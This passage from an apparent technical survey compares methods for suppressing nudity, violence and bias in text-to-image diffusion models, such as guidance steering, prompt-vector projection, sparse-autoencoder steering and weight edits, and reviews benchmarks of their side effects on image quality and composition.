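$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\left(1,\;s_S\left|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)\right|\right)&\text{if }\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)<\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_S$ is the safety scale and $\tau$ a threshold. (The published formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but the paper's text describes a cap at 1.)

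In the earlier guidance example, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. If it predicts 0.35 for the list of harms, the prediction with the prompt minus the prediction for the harms is −0.05. With $s_S=1000$ and $\tau=0.01$, this difference is below the threshold and $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1. Then $\gamma$ is 0.15, and the combined value at a guidance scale of 7.5 is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.175, compared with 0.95 for ordinary guidance. If the network instead predicts 0.1 for the harms, the difference of 0.2 exceeds the threshold and the value stays at 0.95.

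SLD also has a warm-up, a number of early steps during which the safety term stays off so that the picture's layout can settle. A momentum term strengthens the push wherever it keeps pointing the same way. Schramowski and colleagues offer four presets, which they tested on all seven I2P categories:

| Preset | Warm-up steps | $s_S$ | $\tau$ | Unsafe rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
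| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

The weak preset usually removes splashes of blood but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. The max preset has no warm-up, and its threshold is so high that the safety term acts on almost every number from the first step. At max, the detectors still flag 9 per cent of images as unsafe, but this is roughly their false-alarm rate, so the real share may be close to zero. FID gets worse with every increase in strength.

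### Moving the prompt's vectors

Often only a few words of a prompt carry the harmful meaning. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) looks for those words and changes their vectors before the denoiser receives them.

The method starts with a matrix $C$ whose columns are text vectors for unsafe phrases such as "Pornography". The projection $P_C=C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$ gives the part of any vector that lies in the unsafe space spanned by these columns, and $I-P_C$ gives the rest. For each token in the prompt, the method averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe space. If leaving out "naked" makes the distance unusually large, then "naked" brought the prompt closer to that space. The method flags a token when its distance is more than 1 per cent above the mean for the other tokens.

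A flagged vector $p$ then becomes

$$p_{\text{proj}}=P_{\mathcal I}(I-P_C)\,p$$

The second projection, $P_{\mathcal I}$, returns the result to the space spanned by the prompt's own averaged vectors. Yoon and colleagues found that deleting a token or replacing it with an unrelated one disrupts the sentence and lowers image quality.

SAFREE also adapts its strength to the prompt. It uses the changed vectors for $10\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}}))$ denoising steps, rounded to a whole number, and the original vectors for the rest. This gives five steps if the projection hardly turns the vector and seven if it turns it by a right angle, a rather narrow range. Another component weakens image features linked to the flagged words.

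SAFREE's flagging rule compares each token with the rest of the same prompt, so it can flag a word in a harmless caption for standing out by 1 per cent. This may partly explain why SAFREE affects harmless images. In Kim and Ghadiyaram's comparison, its FID on COCO captions was 19.32, against 16.71 for the unsteered model.

*SteerDiff* (Zhang, He and Chen, 2024) instead uses a trained detector, a small classifier that scans single words and short phrases. When it flags a phrase with vector $e$, the program replaces $e$ with $\lambda We+(1-\lambda)e$, where $W$ is a matrix trained on pairs such as "killed" and "saved", and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The classifier judged 99.9 per cent of harmless COCO captions correctly, yet the average match between picture and caption fell from 0.81 to 0.78. That drop is hard to explain if the program changed only one caption in a thousand. Zhang,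 He and Chen also expect a fixed strength to overcorrect borderline prompts.

### Concept vectors inside the denoiser

Li and colleagues need no labelled images to find the vector $c$ that they add to the U-Net's narrowest layer. To learn "female", they have the model draw 1,000 pictures of a woman, add noise to them, and ask the same model, now frozen, to predict the noise when the prompt says only "a photo of a person". The prompt no longer mentions gender, but the pictures still show it. Only $c$ can change, so training pushes the missing information into it:

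$$c^*=\arg\min_c\sum\left\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{+},t,y^{-},c)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t^{+}$ is a noisy picture that shows the concept and $y^{-}$ is the prompt that leaves it out. The vector has 81,920 numbers and, after 10,000 training steps, works for prompts it was not trained on. For example, a vector for "running" learned from dogs also makes cats run.

To improve safety, Li and colleagues train a vector to represent the absence of a concept. The model first generates images from the prompt "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt. The vector is then trained on these images with "a gorgeous person" alone as the prompt, so it has to represent whatever kept them from being sexual. Adding this "anti-sexual" vector lowered the unsafe rate on I2P's sexual prompts from 37 to 22 per cent, while learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it lowered the rate only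 to 30 per cent. They suspect that subtraction pushes the model in a direction the vector was not trained for.

Across all I2P categories, the unsafe rate fell from 41 to 27 per cent, while FID rose from 14.09 to 15.98. Adding the vectors to other methods also lowered the rate, from 20 to 16 per cent with SLD and from 32 to 27 per cent with ESD.

Li and colleagues learned a vector for each of the seven categories and tried adding them together, starting with the most effective. Unsafe content fell as they added more, but the pictures looked worse. The pictures also matched their prompts less well, because a large combined vector pulls them away from what the user asked for. In the end, Li and colleagues kept two vectors, one against sexual content and one against violence.

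### Concept Steerers and sparse autoencoders

A single number in a text vector usually contributes to many concepts, and each concept is spread over many numbers, so a program can't suppress nudity just by lowering one of them. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites the vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, where each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing.

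Kim and Ghadiyaram use a version called a k-sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns a text vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right)\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations. For nudity, Kim and Ghadiyaram use 3,072 features, four times the 768 numbers in a text vector, and set $k$ to 32. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature, so the decoder rebuilds every vector from at most 32 directions.

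Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Because only a few features are available for each vector, a feature reduces the error more if it captures something that recurs across prompts, which is why people can often read features as concepts. Some features stop activating during training. A second term in the loss brings these dead features back into use by having up to 256 of them reconstruct the part of $x$ that the other features missed.

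The training data are text vectors from the I2P prompts, taken from the tenth of the text encoder's twelve layers. Training runs for 10,000 steps and does not touch the image model. Afterwards, the user describes a concept $C$ in words. For nudity, Kim and Ghadiyaram use a list that includes "naked", "bare" and "topless". With $x_C$ for the vectors of that text, the steering rule is

$$x_{\text{steered}}=x+W_{\text{dec}}\left(\lambda\cdot\mathrm{ENC}(x_C)\right)$$

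ENC is the encoder, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A positive $\lambda$ adds the concept and a negative one removes it. The nudity experiments set $\lambda$ to −0.5 for I2P and −0.7 for hard prompts.

To illustrate the rule, suppose that text vectors have only two numbers and the autoencoder has two features, "nudity" with direction (0.8, 0.6) and "beach" with direction (0, 1). A prompt about sunbathing contains 0.5 of nudity and 1 of beach, so its vector is 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) + (0, 1) = (0.4, 1.3). Encoding the concept text gives activations of 2 for nudity and 0 for beach.

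At $\lambda=-0.1$, the rule adds −0.2 × (0.8, 0.6), giving (0.24, 1.18), which has the same amount of beach but 0.3 of nudity instead of 0.5. At $\lambda=-0.25$, only beach remains, and the vector is (0, 1). At $\lambda=-0.5$, the rule subtracts twice the original amount of nudity, giving (−0.4, 0.7), which contains −0.5 of nudity. The denoiser may never have received such a vector in training.

A prompt about an empty beach, with the vector (0, 1), becomes (−0.8, 0.4) at $\lambda=-0.5$, although it had no nudity to remove. The rule computes one shift from the concept text, without encoding the user's prompt, and applies it to every prompt. A caption about sheep in a field therefore gets the same shift as a request for pornography.

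Kim and Ghadiyaram also drop the TopK step when they steer, because it discarded information needed to remove the concept and keep the picture intact. The shift can therefore involve far more than the 32 features used in training, which makes it harder to see as an adjustment to one isolated concept. The autoencoder does seem to contribute something. When they skipped it and subtracted the concept's text vector directly, the example pictures kept some of the nudity or lost quality, but the paper gives no rates for this comparison.

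With $\lambda=-0.1$, the unsafe rate for nudity on I2P dropped from 17.8 to 2.59 per cent. Each further step of 0.1 reduced it by less, to 1.23, 0.87, 0.60 and finally 0.36 per cent at −0.5. Kim and Ghadiyaram report only one FID and one CLIP score for the method, with no breakdown by strength, so their results don't show whether the last few steps made the images worse or less faithful to the prompt. They do say that high strengths sometimes change objects and identities. For example, adding winter weather to a picture changed the style of a bench.

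The final figure of 0.36 per cent probably makes the method look slightly safer than it is. The autoencoder was trained on the I2P prompts, and the published comparisons of layers, autoencoder sizes and steering strengths for nudity all use the unsafe rate on those same prompts. The hard prompts are a fairer test because training did not include them, and on these the unsafe rate fell from 87.05 to 4.28 per cent. Violence was much harder to suppress. On 750 hard prompts for violent images, steering at the best layer still left 43.73 per cent of images unsafe.

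### What stronger steering costs

Kim and Ghadiyaram evaluated the steering methods on the same nudity tests as the weight edits in the previous section. Their table also includes a plain negative prompt and TraSCE, which strengthens negative prompting by computing gradients during generation.

| Method | Unsafe rate, I2P | Unsafe rate, hard prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.8% | 87.05% | 16.71 | 31.3 |
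| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 26.98% | 18.33 | 30.1 |
| SLD medium | 3.95% | 64.42% | 21.17 | 29.8 |
| SLD strong | 2.28% | 47.33% | 24.40 | 29.1 |
| SLD max | 1.74% | 32.41% | 28.75 | 28.4 |
| SAFREE | 1.45% | 33.52% | 19.32 | 30.1 |
| Self-discovered directions (Li and colleagues) | 3.77% | 57.10% | 22.16 | 31.1 |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.75% | 17.41 | 29.9 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.28% | 18.67 | 30.8 |

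The three SLD rows show most clearly how image quality declines as suppression gets stronger. On I2P, the medium preset lowers the share of unsafe images by about 14 percentage points and raises FID by 4.5. Going from medium to max lowers the unsafe share by another 2.2 points and raises FID by another 7.6, which is more than ten times the increase in FID per point removed. The extra strength is more worthwhile for an operator who expects deliberate attacks, since it halves the unsafe rate on hard prompts from 64 to 32 per cent.

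A plain negative prompt also beats SLD's max preset in every column. SLD compared better in its developers' own test on all seven categories, where a negative prompt left 18 per cent of images unsafe, about the same as SLD medium and worse than strong or max. The developers also point out that a negative prompt changes the picture more and takes away a tool that users want for their own purposes. SLD's list covers 20 harms while this table counts only nudity, so some of SLD's guidance may act on harms that the test doesn't measure.

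Steering reduced image quality in both the developers' own tests and Kim and Ghadiyaram's, but the loss was larger in the latter. SLD max raised FID by 4.3 in its developers' test and by 12.0 in Kim and Ghadiyaram's. The vectors of Li and colleagues raised it by 1.9 and 5.5, respectively. Kim and Ghadiyaram used only 10,000 images, but that shouldn't triple the difference between a steered model and its original.

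With Concept Steerers, FID worsened from 16.71 to 18.67 and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8, so the table doesn't quite support the abstract's claim that the method "does not compromise the generation quality". All four weight edits in the earlier table have a better FID than Concept Steerers but a worse CLIP score. A fairer summary would be that the loss is small and that pictures still match their prompts unusually well. Participants in a small user study liked steered and unsteered pictures about equally, so the rise in FID may not be visible in a typical image.

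The safety ranking also depends partly on small differences. Concept Steerers did not come first on two of the hard prompt sets, but Kim and Ghadiyaram note that the gaps there were only one to seven images. Some of its leads are similarly small. On I2P's 4,703 prompts, its rate of 0.36 per cent is about 17 unsafe images, and TraSCE's 0.45 per cent is about 21. On P4D, a set of 151 attack prompts, it produced three unsafe images and TraSCE produced six. Its only large lead over TraSCE is on the 1,000 prompts of MMA-Diffusion, where the rates were 6.0 and 16.6 per cent. MACE is still more robust than any of the steering methods on the hard prompts.

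Concept Steerers adds less time than the other methods because its shift needs no extra passes through the denoiser. It takes 3.16 seconds per image, compared with 3.02 for the unsteered model, 4.24 for SAFREE, 8.59 for SLD max and 15.62 for TraSCE.

### Guidance from an outside vision model

A shift that applies to every prompt always makes harmless images at least slightly worse. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) mostly avoids this by checking each image as it forms and intervening only when something is wrong.

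At each denoising step, the program estimates what the finished picture would look like if all the remaining noise came off at once. With $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ for the known proportions of image and noise, the estimate is

$$\hat{z}_0=\frac{z_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta}{\alpha_t}$$

The decoder turns this estimate into an image, which a separate, unmodified vision model evaluates. One version uses CLIP to compare the image with 17 words related to nudity and 100 everyday words such as "apple" and "bed". The other uses InternVL2, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether the image contains revealing nudity or sexual content. The score $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds, which for InternVL2 are the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No".

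If the probability $p$ of unwanted content is 0.5 or less, the program carries on as usual. If it is higher, the program adds some fresh noise and then shifts the latent in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

$$z\leftarrow z-\lambda\,p\,\nabla_z\,\ell$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 10, and multiplying by $p$ makes the correction larger when the vision model's confidence is higher. The operator needs only a list of forbidden words or a question, not training images.

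Tan and colleagues tested both versions on four sets of hard prompts. The unsafe rates below are averages over the four sets:

| Method | Unsafe rate | FID | CLIP score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.7% | 20.50 | 31.48 | 4.01 |
| SAFREE | 33.4% | 23.51 | 31.09 | 5.32 |
| CLIP as guide | 14.5% | 20.73 | 31.48 | 6.70 |
| InternVL2 as guide | 8.0% | 21.11 | 31.18 | 10.32 |

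With CLIP as the guide, harmless pictures are almost as good as before on both measures. This is the strongest evidence so far that selective steering can preserve their quality. But generation takes 1.7 times as long with CLIP and 2.6 times as long with InternVL2.

These unsafe rates are not directly comparable with Kim and Ghadiyaram's, because Tan and colleagues used fewer Ring-A-Bell prompts and, for most prompt sets, a less sensitive detector setting. SAFREE's average is almost the same in both papers, but only by coincidence. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, it failed 46 per cent of the time in Kim and Ghadiyaram's test and 9 per cent in Tan and colleagues'. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, it failed 36 per cent of the time in the first test and 59 per cent in the second.

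The method's results depend on the model that guides it. Tan and colleagues tried InternVL2 in four sizes and measured FID on 1,000 harmless captions. The three larger versions scored about 75, while the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, scored a much worse 143. It probably raised many false alarms, each of which made the program steer a harmless picture unnecessarily. With CLIP, however, a larger version did worse than the one they chose. They also noticed fine, unnatural texture in some steered pictures, and the same method reduced quality far more on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5.

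### Steering for fairness

Checking pictures one at a time cannot detect the kind of unfairness described earlier, because nothing is wrong with any single picture of a male doctor. The imbalance appears only across many pictures, so a fairness method has to act on all of them.

Safety steering can remove part of an unfair pattern as a side effect. Schramowski and colleagues repeated their test of prompts such as "japanese body" with SLD's strong preset. The average share of explicit nudes across 50 countries fell from 35 to 9.25 per cent, and Japan's share fell from over 75 to 12 per cent. The pattern weakened but persisted, since countries with a higher share before steering still tended to have a higher share afterwards (rank correlation 0.52).

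Li and colleagues aim at the mix itself. Besides the randomly chosen "male" and "female" vectors, they use three for race: Black, white and Asian. They chose these groups because CLIP, which they use to classify the results, recognises them fairly reliably. The table gives deviation ratios, where 0 means an even mix, averaged over 36 professions:

| Test | No steering | UCE | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
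| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

On plain prompts, the vectors reduce bias about as well as UCE, which rebalances each profession by editing the model's weights. Adding "successful" to the prompt brings back much of the bias UCE removed, because the word has its own bias and was not on the list of things to correct. The vectors lose much less of their effect. Li and colleagues learned them from pictures of a "person" and add them to the image signals, so they don't depend on a list of words to correct.

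Some professions remained heavily skewed despite the improved averages. The ratio for construction workers only fell from 1.00 to 0.80, so about 90 per cent of the pictures still showed one gender. The ratio was still 0.72 for hairdressers and 0.62 for nurses. A vector of fixed size seems too weak for the most skewed professions, and a larger one would risk the loss of quality that Li and colleagues saw when they combined safety vectors. At the size they used, the CLIP score on the profession prompts fell only slightly, from 27.51 to 27.33 for gender and to 27.19 for race.

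Azam and Akhtar steer both the text encoder and the U-Net. They train one small network to imitate the text encoder and another to imitate the U-Net's internal signals, using prompts about age, gender, race and safety. A step called whitening then removes correlations between the numbers in the learned vectors, so that changing gender, for example, is less likely to change age too. During generation, they add the vectors for the chosen concepts to the original signals, each with its own strength. Steering the U-Net worked best during the first 30 per cent of the steps, while steering the text encoder produced larger changes in appearance and clothing.

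Azam and Akhtar report very large gains in fairness. The average deviation ratio over 35 professions fell from 0.67 to 0.05, and the gender ratio for nurses fell from 1.00 to 0.04. Their comparison with the method of Li and colleagues is less certain, because they report a gender ratio of 0.51 for teachers with that method, while Li and colleagues measured 0.04. Azam and Akhtar's two-part method also cut the unsafe rate on I2P from 41 to 20 per cent, the same rate as SLD in their test.

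It is unclear how much this reduces image quality, because Azam and Akhtar's main results include side-by-side pictures but no FID or CLIP score. They acknowledge that someone has to tune several strengths by hand, and that an operator could use the same mechanism to make the model's output worse by swapping in harmful concepts.

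## Independent comparisons of what suppression damages

Developers' own tests are hard to compare, so several research groups have run many methods through a single protocol. They also looked for damage that COCO captions and FID mostly miss. An edited model can produce good-looking pictures but still give an object the wrong colour, and removing Pikachu can leave it unable to draw a banana.

### Composition on harmless prompts

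*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods for suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of its example prompts, "a green banana and a brown dog", has nothing to do with nudity. A model must include both objects and also give each the right colour, a skill known as attribute binding. In the images published for this prompt, the unedited model does both, while several edited models drop an object or mix up the colours. Other prompts specify a spatial relation (a banana to the left of a dog) or a number (three bananas).

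The researchers measured these skills with two public benchmarks, leaving out any prompt that mentions nudity. T2I-CompBench++ has eight categories, including colour, texture, position and counting. GenEval scores single objects, pairs of objects, colours, positions and counts.

Suppression was measured on 200 I2P prompts related to nudity. ChatGPT rewrote each prompt without the nudity, for example turning "a naked man" into "a man", and a vision model checked how well the pictures generated from the rewritten prompts matched their text. This tests the models on harmless requests that are as close as possible to the forbidden ones.

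The table shows selected results. Composition is the average score on T2I-CompBench++, and both middle columns show the change from the unedited model. ResAlign has two versions, and "u" marks the one that puts more weight on usefulness.

| Method | Nudity suppressed | Composition | Harmless rewrites | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | – | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.04 |
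| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.82 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 17.96 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | −4.0% | 18.18 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% | 18.49 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% | 22.97 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −80.6% | 49.49 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.11 |

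EraseDiff and Scissorhands suppress all the nudity, but they damage the model so badly that it is no longer useful. EraseDiff tends to put a generic figure in the middle of the picture regardless of the prompt. SalUn and Scissorhands produce repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls.

AdvUnlearn's damage is harder to notice. It loses 37 per cent of the composition score and often ignores the first object in a prompt, yet its FID rises only from 17.87 to 18.48. ResAlign-u has practically the same FID but loses only 3 per cent of the composition score. FID can't distinguish the two models because it doesn't use the prompts, so a realistic picture of a brown dog isn't penalised even if the prompt also asked for a banana. FID does detect a collapse as severe as EraseDiff's, but that damage is also obvious from the images.

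On GenEval, AdvUnlearn's score falls by 43 per cent when prompts ask for two objects. Its average loss is only 10 per cent, which seems to contradict the first benchmark, but that average includes single-object prompts, which AdvUnlearn handles as well as the original model does.

Suppression damages some skills more than others. On average across all the methods, the T2I-CompBench++ score for position in the picture plane fell by 41 per cent and the score for colour by 29 per cent. The score for shape fell by only 10 per cent, even though most methods slightly improved it.

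### Whether ACE refutes the trade-off

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that suppression and composition consistently trade off against each other. ACE looks like a counterexample, since it suppresses 99.5 per cent of the nudity with no change in its average composition score.

*ACE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains the network's prompt-free prediction to lean towards the target concept, such as nudity. Guidance pushes pictures away from that prediction, so it now also pushes pictures away from nudity, whatever the prompt. The researchers designed this to stop people from editing an existing picture into a forbidden one, even when the prompt might mention only sunglasses.

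Although ACE's average score did not change, its score for position in the picture plane fell by 31 per cent, from 0.117 to 0.080, while its texture score rose by 9 per cent and its shape score by 6. ACE also lost 15 per cent on GenEval's position test, but the unedited model passes that test only 3.3 per cent of the time, so the drop is half a percentage point and could easily be noise. The 15 per cent loss on the harmless rewrites is more worrying. Those prompts mostly concern people, and steering every picture away from nudity plausibly affects pictures of people more than pictures of objects.

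ACE's suppression is also weaker against deliberate attacks. In its developers' own test, three kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded 20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 95 per cent against the unedited model and 17 per cent against AdvUnlearn.

Even so, ACE and ResAlign-u show that strong suppression doesn't have to wreck composition in general. Six of the tested versions suppress all the nudity, and their composition losses range from 3 to 84 per cent. MACE suppresses less than ACE and does more damage. Much of the apparent trade-off therefore comes from some methods being worse than others.

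The evidence for a trade-off is stronger for prompts close to the suppressed concept. Every method that suppressed at least 97.5 per cent of the nudity lost at least 11 per cent on the harmless rewrites. UCE and Receler lost 2 and 4 per cent, but they let through 6.5 and 5 per cent of the nudity. The comparison used 200 prompts and one setting per method, so a better edit could still avoid the trade-off.

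Varying the strength of a single method while holding everything else fixed is a cleaner test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the developers of TRCE, did this in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* with the medium, strong and max presets of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). These removed 58, 80 and 92 per cent of unsafe images respectively. Image quality declined at every step, as in the earlier tests of SLD, with FID on harmless captions rising from 24.0 to 27.7 to 33.4.

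### Suppressing several kinds of harm at once

Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods and presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against nudity, violence and horror together. They collected 5,637 prompts from four sources, including I2P and the message board 4chan. Three experts labelled the unedited model's pictures and marked 42 per cent as unsafe. The team used these labels to choose an automatic detector, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture.

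Each text-based method received the same 14 keywords to suppress, such as "nudity", "corpse" and "distorted face". Methods that learn from images received 600 images generated from those keywords.

| Method | Reduction in unsafe images | FID on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|
| SLD max | 91.8% | 33.43 |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 26.32 |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 24.70 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 51.24 |
| SPM | 5.5% | 19.40 |
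| ESD-u | 5.4% | 17.77 |

ESD-u's weak result is surprising because it did well against nudity in earlier tests. When Chen and colleagues gave it the single keyword "nudity", it removed 72 per cent of the nudity on I2P. The list of 14 keywords seems to have made it fail, which they attribute to settings that need tuning for each concept. ESD-u also has the best FID in the table, as would be expected of an edit that changes almost nothing.

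MACE has the opposite problem. Its FID of 51.24 is the worst of the group, a collapse in image quality like the one in the TRCE paper's test on all seven I2P categories.

AdvUnlearn removed 71 per cent of the unsafe images, more than any other weight edit. When the researchers trained it for one theme at a time, it removed 94 per cent of those produced by adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn took ten hours to train, compared with a few minutes for most of the others.

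The study also measured whether a nudity edit removes the right body parts. A detector counted exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks as one group, and feet, armpits and bellies as another. SLD's medium preset reduced the first group by 12 percentage points more than the second. SalUn reduced the first group by 6 points less than the second, so it was less effective on the parts it was meant to remove. SalUn learns from unsafe pictures, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it came to associate the whole human body with nudity.

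Filtering unsafe images out of the training data had surprisingly little effect on unsafe output. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, produced only 2 per cent fewer unsafe pictures than version 1.4 across the four prompt sets.

### Damage to related concepts

Nudity has no obvious list of closely related concepts, so researchers usually study collateral damage by removing more concrete things. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 33 targets, covering celebrities, artists' styles, intellectual property such as cartoon characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. For each target, the edited model generated ten images for each of the 100 dictionary words whose CLIP vectors are closest to the target's.

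The unedited model generated the right content 59 per cent of the time. UCE scored 54 per cent, SLD 50, MACE 31 and ESD 26. Selective Amnesia scored 13 per cent and needs more than 470 GPU-hours per edit.

Suppression can damage words that nobody would think to protect. Before Pikachu was removed, the model drew a banana in eight out of ten attempts. It succeeded in only two after removal with ESD, one with Receler and four with MACE, and the banana in the published MACE example is the wrong colour. Bananas have little in common with Pikachu except being yellow, and the edits also damaged lemons, which are yellow too.

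In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five methods on 206 target concepts and compared how removing a target affected similar concepts and randomly chosen ones. The unedited model drew both kinds of object correctly about 94 per cent of the time. After MACE removed an everyday object, the model drew random objects correctly 92 per cent of the time and similar objects 79 per cent. For ESD, the figures were 88 and 75 per cent. Removing "bicycle", for example, also made the model worse at drawing motorbikes.

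FID also failed to detect this damage. It improved from 42.85 to 34.81 when ESD removed objects, even though the model had lost a fifth of its ability to draw similar things.

Erasure also changed who appears in pictures of "a person", but not in a consistent direction. ESD made these pictures lean more towards men for all five kinds of erased target, though the scores were small. Wei and colleagues write that ESD also increases ethnic bias, but in their table of CLIP-based scores, ESD's values for ethnicity are equal to or lower than the original model's.

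Protecting other concepts during an edit can weaken the suppression, at least when those concepts are close to the target. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found that most edits to remove an animal or object cut accuracy on lookalikes from 85 to about 65 per cent. They then removed "cat" while adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve. Images of the similar animals improved but kept some distortions, and cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. Adding unrelated things such as houses and boats didn't help.

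### Descriptions, narrower terms and stray attributes

An edit can damage harmless concepts and still fail to remove its target. Wei and colleagues requested removed objects by description instead of by name, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for a dog. MACE blocked 98.6 per cent of requests that named the object but only 70.5 per cent of those that used a long description. Even the lower figure overstates MACE's effect, because the unedited model fails to draw the object from such descriptions 23 per cent of the time.

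In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) examined how the effects of edits spread through a hierarchy of concepts. They grouped 79 everyday objects under 11 broader terms, such as "vehicle" and "food", and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". They tested six weight edits on the resulting 5,056 prompts.

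Removing a broader term had little effect on the things it covers. After edits to remove "vehicle", 92 to 95 per cent of pictures for prompts such as "a car" or "a red car" still showed a vehicle, compared with 96 per cent before. The edits worked best on kitchen items, which still appeared in 59 to 66 per cent of pictures.

A small test by Chen and colleagues suggests that "violence" and "horror", which are broad terms like "vehicle" but more likely targets for suppression, have the same problem. A negative prompt of "violence" removed 89 per cent of the unsafe pictures for prompts about corpses but only 39 per cent for prompts about blood. "Horror" removed just 5 per cent for prompts about human flesh, while "human flesh" removed all the unsafe pictures for prompts about horror. Developers therefore can't safely assume that suppressing a general term will also suppress the specific concepts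 it covers.

Removing an object from a model can cause its attributes to appear on other objects. After an edit removes "couch", the prompt "a blue couch and a potted plant" can produce two blue potted plants. Saha and colleagues tested many such pairs and found that the attribute appeared on the wrong object 35 per cent of the time in the unedited model, and between 52 per cent (UCE) and 61 per cent (SPM) of the time after the edits. In one example, attention maps show the model's attention for "wooden" moving from a removed bench to a bird, which then came out wooden.

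Attributes left with no object to attach to may explain part of the binding damage that Komaei Koma and colleagues measured, but they can't explain all of it, because the prompts didn't contain the removed concept.

Removing "red couch", "large couch" and the other variants one after another also suppressed couches better than removing them all at once. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) instead presents a method that automatically adds the narrower terms to the edit, then re-attaches attributes to the objects that remain.

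### Where the comparisons agree and clash

Four of these studies measured how well a model still draws things it was supposed to keep, and three edits appear in all of them. The table shows the share of correct pictures. The first three columns cover related concepts, using the figures for objects where a study reports those separately. The last column covers everything outside the removed concept.

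| Method | Moon and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Amara and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59% | 95% | 85% | 92% |
| UCE | 54% | 86% | 83% | 67% |
| MACE | 31% | 79% | 66% | 55% |
| ESD | 26% | 75% | 66% | 54% |

In every comparison, UCE preserves the most and MACE preserves slightly more than ESD. This ranking holds across different targets, prompts and detectors, and is more consistent than the rankings in the developers' own papers.

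UCE's lead partly reflects weaker suppression. In the tests by Moon and colleagues, the target still appeared in 25 per cent of its pictures, compared with 15 per cent for MACE and 14 per cent for ESD. Amara and colleagues found a similar gap. But in Wei and colleagues' test, UCE was the best of the five methods at blocking long descriptions of objects.

Estimates of the damage differ between studies. UCE causes a drop of 25 percentage points in the last column, but Wei and colleagues found a drop of only one point on randomly chosen objects. Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Wei and colleagues asked for "an image of" a single object, while Saha and colleagues often added a size, a colour and a material. If the prompts do explain the difference, plain prompts understate the damage, which would fit the composition results.

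The studies disagree more sharply about unsafe content. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that UCE suppressed 93.5 per cent of nudity. Moon and colleagues found that it barely reduced unsafe content, from 65 to 60 per cent of pictures, in a test that used new prompts written by a language model, covered more than nudity, and relied on the broad detector Q16. On the ordinary I2P prompts, the rate they measured rose slightly with UCE, from 34 to 36 per cent. The accuracy of a claim that an edit "removes unsafe content" could therefore depend heavily on what counts as unsafe.

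None of the studies found a method that was best on every measure. Moon and colleagues rank UCE first on average, but their average includes computing time and several measures of quality as well as suppression, on which UCE came sixth out of seven. An operator who cares mainly about safety would choose Receler from the same table, but the resulting model would draw related concepts about half as often as the original.

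### One old model

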